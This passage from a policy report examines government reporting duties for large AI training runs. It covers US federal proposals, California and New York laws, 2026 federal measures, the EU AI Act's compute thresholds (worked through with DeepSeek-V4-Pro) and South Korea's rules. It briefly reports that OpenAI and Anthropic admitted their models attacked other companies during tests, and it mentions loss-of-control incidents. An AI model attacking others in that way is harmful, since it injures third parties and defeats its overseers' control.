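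| TII | United Arab Emirates | Falcon-180B | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| SK Telecom | South Korea | A.X K1 | 2.0 × 10^24 |

China is the only country besides the United States with several developers at this scale. The ranking within China is uncertain because Zhipu's first place depends on the doubtful estimate for GLM-4-Plus. Zhipu's more recent GLM-4.6, from September 2025, used only about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI rates its compute estimate for Doubao-pro as high-precision because it is based on the model's size and amount of training data. DeepSeek is the best known of these companies abroad, but none of its models with a known compute total has reached 10^25 FLOP.

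France is on the list because of Mistral AI. Mistral Large 2 came out in 2024, and Epoch AI's capability data contain no compute figures for Mistral's 2025 models, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral Small 1.1. Medium 3 scored about as well on the capabilities index as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimated that the original June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used well over 10^25 FLOP, but by May 2025 a developer could have matched the October version with less compute. Without more disclosure from Mistral, there is no good way to tell whether France's total has grown.

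Google DeepMind is far ahead of every other developer in Britain. Epoch AI's chart appears to credit nine models to Britain alone, but DeepMind developed six of them before the merger, which leaves only about three since early 2024. No other British developer appears on the list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Britain therefore hosts one of the world's largest developers only if a company with British laboratories and an American owner counts.

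Gulf states control both of the region's developers in the table, TII and Aramco. Aramco's place above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is uncertain, because Epoch AI rates its estimate for Aramco's Metabrain model as low-precision, and a figure 10% lower would put the model below the threshold.

South Korea's SK Telecom released A.X K1 in 2026, which would need five times as much compute to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Japan and Canada each have at least one model above 10^23 FLOP, according to Our World in Data, but neither country appears on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25. Bett counts one notable Canadian model for 2024. If any of these three countries adopted the EU's threshold, it might have no domestic models to apply it to.

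### Countries that host data centres but few developers

The United States and China have both large developers and large computing capacity. Other countries often have one without the other. Malaysia is the clearest example of a country that mainly hosts data centres. It receives large shipments of computer systems from Taiwan and contains the Johor cluster associated with ByteDance, but it is not among the 20 places that Our World in Data credits with a model above 10^23 FLOP.

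The United Arab Emirates is harder to classify. It hosts a developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, which trained its largest documented model, Falcon-180B, in the cloud of an American company, Amazon. If Amazon's machines were outside the country, counting the chips inside it would not have detected that training. Counting models would not measure how much computing foreign companies do in the country.

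Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is almost the same as the share located in the United States since 2022, but it counts compute by owner rather than location, so some of the 18% outside the United States and China belongs to these five companies.

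Whether a country hosts large developers or only data centres affects what its government can find out. Malaysia could ask data centre operators who rents their machines, but it has no large developer to ask about training. France can ask Mistral about a model wherever the company trained it. Britain hosts DeepMind's researchers, but DeepMind's parent company in California controls much of the hardware, so a British authority might need to ask the parent company how much compute a Gemini model had used.

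## What a reporting duty consists of, and the American attempt at one

A law that makes developers tell a government about large training runs has to settle seven things:

1. who must report
2. what triggers the duty
3. when reports are due
4. what they must contain
5. which authority receives them
6. how that authority keeps them secret
7. what happens to anyone who fails to report

Two US federal documents cover nearly all of this list, though neither is in force. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, proposed a rule that would have set up a permanent procedure for carrying out the order's instructions.

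### Who had to report, and what triggered the duty

The order covered companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The order also covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster.

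A company can't be sure that a model will fit that description before training it. The order therefore set numerical triggers, which applied until the Commerce Department chose its own:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second

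The biological threshold was a thousandth of the general one, so it could catch narrow models that a 10^26 threshold would miss.

The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), kept the two general thresholds and left biological models to a separate survey. It also changed the definition of a cluster to require a network faster than 300 gigabits per second, but no longer required the machines to be in one data centre. A company could not have avoided the duty by splitting its chips between neighbouring buildings linked by a fast enough network.

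The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. An American company would therefore have had to report a run it carried out in Malaysia. It is less clear whether the rule would have covered foreign subsidiaries, because a subsidiary incorporated abroad is a separate company, not a branch. That could have mattered for Google DeepMind's British operations.

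The rule also left open whether a developer had to add together the compute used in different stages of training. The order's threshold applied to all the compute used to train a model, while the rule's applied to a "training run", defined as any process by which a model learns from data, including pre-training and later fine-tuning. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would have exceeded the rule's threshold only if the two were added together.

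BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters in September 2024. It expected the reports to take about 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, a small burden next to the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run.

### Converting the cluster threshold into chips

An Nvidia H100 has a top speed of about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the number of H100s needed to reach the cluster threshold is:

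10^20 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 101,000

Chips run faster when they use shorter numbers, but the proposed rule did not specify a number format, referring only to "integer or floating-point operations". It did exclude sparsity, a feature that doubles a chip's advertised speed by skipping calculations when half the parameters in each small group are zero.

| How the operations are counted | H100 top speed (operations per second) | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
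|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 51,000 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | 25,000 |

The choice between the first two rows would determine whether many real clusters counted. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's site at Horinger is above the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic but below it in 16-bit. An American company with the same chips could have read the rule either way. The words "for AI training" don't specify which format to use, because developers train in both. DeepSeek, for instance, did much of the arithmetic for V3 in 8-bit.

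The simplest fix would be to specify a number format. American export controls instead use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either its 16-bit speed (989 × 16) or its 8-bit speed (1,979 × 8). BIS administers those controls, so it already had a measure that would have removed most of the ambiguity.

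### From notification to answers

Under the proposed rule, a company would email BIS on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete response and seven to clarify an unclear one.

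If a company that had filed a notice had nothing more to report, it had to confirm this for each of the next seven quarters.

The six-month outlook would have given BIS early warning of most runs, since companies book chips and power well in advance. A run planned at short notice could still have escaped until it was over. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 35% utilisation, would perform 10^26 operations in:

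10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.35) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days

A company that decided on 16 April to do such a run and started it in May could have finished before its next notice was due in July. A duty to update BIS whenever plans changed would have closed this gap.

BIS's questions had to cover four topics: training activities and how the company protected them from attack; who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how those weights were secured; the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behaviour; and anything else relevant to safety or national security. BIS could ask about other matters.

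The list left out the amount of compute used, so BIS might have learned that a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP without learning by how much. It also left out the location and total computing power of clusters, even though the order expressly required both. BIS would presumably have asked for these details, but the rule didn't guarantee that it would.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law on reporting AI training, so the government relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act gives the president power to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Presidents had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

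BIS had to explain why AI companies' safety tests were a matter of defence production. It argued that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know, BIS said, which companies were building such models and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military use. BIS added that the government also needed to prepare defence suppliers for adversaries who would use these models.

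This is a reasonable case for a survey of the industry, but a weaker one for an indefinite duty to report every quarter, because it could apply to almost any important technology. The Act's wording is broad, however, and allows the government to require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. BIS could in principle have used those powers to check what companies told it, although the proposed rule included no inspections.

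The Act also supplied the last two parts of the duty, confidentiality and a penalty. Section 705(d) forbids the government to publish the information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The new section of the rule contained no penalty, but under the Act a person who wilfully withholds required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a company that could afford a 10^26 FLOP run, though the threat of prison might have mattered more to its executives.

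### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The reporting rule would have missed foreign developers who rented American machines. Suppose TII had used Amazon's cloud again to train a model with 30 times the compute of Falcon-180B, enough to exceed 10^26 FLOP. TII is not American, so it would have had no duty to notify BIS. Amazon might have had to report the cluster, but not what TII trained on it.

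To address this, Executive Order 14110 separately told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. Each report would have identified the customer and disclosed that the training run existed. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to pass on the same information. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered only models that needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster that met the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, so a customer who used a smaller cluster for longer would not have been reported.

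In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to run Customer Identification Programs, similar to the identity checks that banks carry out. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the proposal left the technical definition of a large model for the Commerce Department to publish later, so companies were commenting on a duty without knowing its scope.

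A cloud company would have had to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that did or could result in such training. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included awareness of a high probability, and the government could infer that awareness if a company had deliberately avoided finding out. The duty would therefore have depended on how much of its customers' work a provider could see.

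### What became of the order and the proposals

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The proposed rule refers to companies that completed the survey, so BIS received some answers. Because of the secrecy provision, the public doesn't know which companies replied or what they disclosed.

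The survey was the only reporting under the order publicly known to have taken place. Comments on the quarterly rule closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal a month later. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before BIS had issued a final rule.

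Comments on the cloud proposal had closed much earlier, on 29 April 2024, according to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* (2024), but BIS had not finalised that rule either. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs but left in place part of the basis for checking customers' identities, an order that Trump had signed at the end of his first term.

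The Biden administration relied on existing powers, so it was able to act within three months, without waiting for Congress. For the same reason, the next president could end the programme by signing an order.

### State laws

Most of the reporting duties now in force or about to start come from the states. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares the enacted version with the federal proposal.

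| Part of the duty | Federal proposal (2024) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | US persons and organisations | developers of frontier models, with extra duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Trigger | a run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 per second | a model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| When | every quarter, with plans for the next six months | within 15 days of discovering a safety incident; normally every three months for risk summaries |
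| Contents | training plans, security, control of the weights, safety tests | critical safety incidents; summaries of the catastrophic risks of using models internally |
| Recipient | BIS | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Secrecy | Defense Production Act | exempt from public-records requests |
| Failure to report | fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |

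California's SB 53 requires developers to publish information about each new frontier model, and large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law's definition of a frontier model expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, which avoids the ambiguity in the federal proposal.

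However, SB 53 does much less to monitor compute than the federal proposal would have done. It uses a compute threshold to decide who is covered, but a developer doesn't have to notify the state when it plans or starts a run above the threshold, or disclose how much compute it used. Owners of large clusters don't have to report them. California could learn about a serious accident at a company without ever having received a list of its large models.

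New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also register with the state, so New York should at least know which companies consider themselves above both thresholds.

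Illinois's SB 315 adds outside checks. In its survey of recent state laws, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles out Illinois for requiring safety audits. Audits help because the other duties rely on developers to describe their own conduct accurately.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws and denied some broadband funding to states whose laws the government considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless a court blocks or Congress overrides them.

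### Federal steps in 2026

By 2 December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and people were arguing over whether it should (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The White House has preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

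The accord's signatories promised four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Information under the accord goes to that committee. The accord may improve safety inside the companies, but it sets no compute threshold or deadline and does not require the companies to tell the government anything, so it gives the government no regular information about training runs. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it also lacks a formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

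A mandatory duty could still follow. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to media accounts cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a rule would require them to report incidents, as California's does.

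An export control does more than any other federal measure to reveal who uses large amounts of compute. On 19 November 2026, BIS introduced a rule on remote access, the use of chips in somebody else's data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

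Dividing 12 million by the H100's score of 15,800 gives about 760 chips, close to the 750 or so in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 1% of the cluster threshold in the old reporting proposal. At 35% utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than 14 months to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model.

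The rule revives part of the cloud proposal's purpose by different means. To show that they had no knowledge of a prohibited use, exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre's refusal to provide this information counts as a warning sign. But the checks concern a customer's ownership and the amount of computing power it rents. An Emirati developer with no Chinese owner could train a model of any size, and the rule would not require anyone to report the run.

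Exporters must report to BIS any chips they ship without a licence to American-owned operations in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Companies must also report when they use an exception for systems that recommend products or content, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

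The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing that it lacked that authority.

The main bill in Congress on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary by Rep. Trahan's office, describes a new under secretary of commerce who would receive registrations and reports of safety incidents, including the theft of model weights and loss of control over a model. The federal government would again have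 an official who receives information about frontier developers, this time under a statute that a president could not revoke alone.

The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on incident reporting, audits and risk transparency. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would let stricter state laws remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him in the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers then, but will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

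## The European Union's notification duty

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to report very large training runs to the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The duty falls on a model's "provider", the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, it mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems and left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

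The Act doesn't explain in detail how to measure compute, so providers turn to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, but they don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a useful example of how the system applies, because its pre-training compute of about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is just below one of the Act's thresholds. The example is based on DeepSeek's published figures and does not describe the company's dealings with the Commission.

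### Two thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. That is hard to check, so as a rough test the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. V4-Pro generates text and used nearly a hundred times that much compute, so it qualifies.

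The test has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP can be. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because it is the typical training compute for a model with a billion parameters and a large training set. Its draft had used 10^22 FLOP, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its smallest example models, which academics and non-profit groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative. One of the eight examples behind the final figure is still below it, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

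The second threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros, several times the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for the compute alone. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

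Crossing the second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, matters even more for an open-weight model like V4-Pro. Below it, a provider that releases a model under a genuinely free licence and publishes its parameters and design doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or appoint a representative in the EU, though it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Above it, the provider loses these exemptions. DeepSeek's obligations could therefore depend on how it used the last 3% of the compute.

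### What counts towards 10^25 FLOP

For this threshold, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Use of compute | Counts? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters | yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | yes |
| Training older weights that the developer reused or merged into the model | yes |
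| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | no |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | no |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | no |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | no |

V4-Pro's pre-training compute is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP below the notification threshold. Reinforcement learning on roughly 760 billion generated tokens would use up that margin. So would generating about three trillion tokens of private training text with a model of V4-Pro's size, even if DeepSeek discarded most of the text. DeepSeek could calculate the total from its own records, but outsiders can't calculate it from the pre-training parameter and token counts alone.

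The exception for teacher models is the most generous. None of the compute used to train V4-Pro's specialist teachers would count toward the threshold. A developer could even use 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the student it sells, and still stay below the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the general rule, because training the teacher clearly contributes to the student's capabilities.

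Providers can use either of the calculations shown for Falcon-180B. The Commission gives the formula 6 × parameters × tokens only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Providers of other models can count the operations in each pass through the network. Every operation counts equally regardless of number format, which avoids the ambiguity in the American cluster threshold.

An estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. If DeepSeek estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25. A provider could therefore exceed the threshold by nearly 30% while believing in good faith that it was below it. Some tolerance is unavoidable when companies estimate compute before training, but it is harder to justify once training has finished and the provider can check its logs.

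### When another company modifies the model

The Commission had to decide when a company that continues training another company's model becomes a provider too. Its test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For V4-Pro:

9.7 × 10^24 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

A company that trained all of V4-Pro's active parameters would reach this threshold after about 11 trillion tokens, more than A.X K1 used for its entire pre-training. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far fewer. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

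If a company modifies a model using 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 41% of the original training compute, it becomes the provider of the modified model. The compute used to train the reused weights counts toward the new total, which is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company has to notify the Commission.

If the company adds only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 21% of the original training compute, the total is still about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the company has not become a provider, and DeepSeek's own model hasn't changed, so on a plain reading of the guidelines, nobody has to notify the Commission. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each using less than a third of the original training compute, and the guidelines contain no rule for adding their compute together.

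If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. If DeepSeek had published nothing about V4-Pro's training data, and V4-Pro was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, a company could have taken on a provider's duties after training it on about 110 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion.

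When a company becomes a provider by modifying a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also poses systemic risk, and the company must notify the Commission. The company's technical documentation only has to cover the modification.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Article 52 of the Act requires a provider to notify "without delay" and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". This is the official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which includes amendments to 27 July 2026.

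The second possibility lets the Commission learn about a model before it exists. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. If a company decided on a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training did not start until June.

At an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek would not yet have had to notify the Commission, but the Commission would expect it to keep track of the total. The Commission considers all of a provider's work on a model after the start of pre-training, including updates after release, to be part of the same model. A model can therefore cross the threshold months after customers start using it.

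Suppose that later training took V4-Pro to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek would have to notify the Commission, but it could argue in the same notification that the model doesn't belong among the most advanced. It might cite its own statement that V4-Pro trails the leading closed models on reasoning. It would need to supply benchmark results or forecasts, and the Commission would also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, here only 10%. Safeguards wouldn't help DeepSeek's argument, because the Commission holds that a risky model with good safeguards still poses a risk that the provider has to manage.

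The provider carries the burden of proof and has to meet its obligations while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the obligations end when it informs the provider. The Commission can reopen the case if the facts change substantially or if the provider gave it misleading information.

This procedure is becoming more important because the threshold is fixed while the most advanced models keep improving. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which it can do without a new Act, but it hadn't committed to doing so. Its priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI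 Act secondary legislation* (2026). Until the threshold changes, rebuttals can release models that are covered only because it is outdated, but the AI Office has to examine the rebuttals one at a time.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission as required, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk. The obligations then apply from the moment the model qualified, and the provider may also face a fine. According to the part of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, the Commission might find out about the model through the AI Office's market monitoring or through formal alerts to the office from a panel of independent scientists.

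The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This power is useful for models like DeepSeek-V3, which was more capable than its training compute would suggest. The obligations for such a model start only when the Commission tells the provider of its decision, which could be long after release. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

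### Who sees the information

A notification can be very short. It should state the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider calculated it. With a 30% margin of error, the actual compute in that example could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can still tell a model just above the threshold from one fifty times larger. The guidelines don't require providers to report where the training took place or who owned the chips.

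The technical documentation contains more information than the notification. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers the model's design, training process and data, and the computational resources and energy used. The provider has to keep it up to date but hands it over only on request.

| Information | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Compute estimate and method | the Commission, through the notification |
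| Technical documentation, including compute and energy | the AI Office on request, and national authorities through the AI Office |
| The model's intended tasks, technical requirements and training data | companies that build products on the model |
| Summary of the training data | the public |
| List of systemic-risk models | the public |

Under the one-third rule, a company that builds on a model may have to compare its own training compute with that of the original model, but the documentation its supplier must give it doesn't have to include that figure.

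Energy figures may be hard to compare for some time. LexisNexis lists energy reporting among the subjects the Commission moved down its agenda for 2026, so providers may have to continue without detailed EU rules on how to measure energy use.

The public therefore gets no compute figures from the system, and independent trackers will still have to make their own estimates. Even an entry on the list wouldn't prove that a model used more than 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute.

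### Developers outside the Union

The duty depends on where a company offers its model, not on where its headquarters or chips are. Offering a model through an online interface, a chatbot or a mobile app counts as placing it on the EU market. Uploading its parameters to a site from which people in the EU can download them also counts if it is part of a commercial activity, even when the download is free. DeepSeek would therefore be V4-Pro's provider in the EU even if it trained the model entirely in China.

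A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market, which gives the AI Office a contact within its jurisdiction. Because of the exemption for open-source models, the office may have no such contact for the provider of an open-weight model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP.

A developer can avoid becoming a provider by clearly excluding the EU from the places where others may distribute or use its model. If a company in Seoul then builds the model into an app and sells the app in Germany, the Commission treats the Seoul company as the provider. That company may not know how much compute the original training took.

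The largest gap concerns models that developers keep to themselves. If an American company trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and uses it only for its own research in California, it has not placed the model on the EU market and doesn't have to notify the Commission. The Commission has narrowed this gap a little by treating internal use as placing on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. An internal model that handles European customers' insurance claims would probably be covered. It is much less clear whether the rule covers a model that only writes code for its successor, or is used to train a smaller model that the company sells. A developer could call such use research, but the Commission could argue that it is essential because the product would not exist without it.

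Article 2(8) of the Act gives developers another argument. As it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), it excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, yet the Commission wants notification before training begins. The two positions are consistent if the early duty covers only models that a company intends to sell in the EU, and the guidelines refer to training "with a view to placing" a model on the market. But intentions are hard to prove. A company that gave late notice could say that it had not decided where to release the model, and the Court of Justice might eventually have to decide whether to accept that excuse.

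Article 52 also places no duty on the companies that own data centres, so if a developer doesn't report a training run, the Commission will not receive a report from whoever rented out the chips.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce any of these obligations for the first year, until its powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, require safety measures and order a model off the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far above the maximum fine in the American proposal.

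The Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office as enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes a scientific panel of 60 experts, a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on a model to report its provider. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful of these for finding an unreported training run, because outsiders rarely know how much compute a closed model used.

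On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One covered security, independent testing and how providers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. As Mondaq describes them, neither set was about training compute or missing notifications. A request is only a preliminary step, though the Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers.

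The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests. The same incidents had prompted questions at a Commission briefing on 11 September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". The Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU, which is awkward because availability there determines whether the Act applies to a model.

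Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No official list had turned up by early December 2026, though one may exist. The Commission might have reasons to hold back some entries. For instance, a provider can notify the Commission months before releasing a model, and publishing the model's name then would reveal an unannounced product.

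A list published now could also leave out many well-known models, because providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That extra time could apply to all 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list and to Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Later models such as GPT-5, Qwen3-Max and GPT-6 Astra are more likely to appear, if their developers offer them in the EU. Epoch AI's speculative estimates for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are above 10^25 FLOP, but Qwen3-Max is close enough to the threshold that its developer, Alibaba, could have grounds to dispute its classification.

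## Reporting in South Korea, China and other countries

South Korea, like the EU, uses training compute to decide which developers must send information to the government. China requires many more companies to file with the state, but the filings cover services offered to the public, whatever the size of the model. Britain and Japan rely mostly on companies' cooperation, and the arrangements in Malaysia and the Gulf track chips.

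### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act leaves most numbers to a presidential decree, which the government issued on 21 January and amended on 20 July, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a note on the draft amendment by the law firm Shin & Kim, describes changes concerning access to AI and public procurement, not compute.

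Article 32 of the Act contains the duty for the largest systems. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) gives three conditions:

1. training used at least 10^26 FLOP in total
2. the system applies cutting-edge AI technology
3. it is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights

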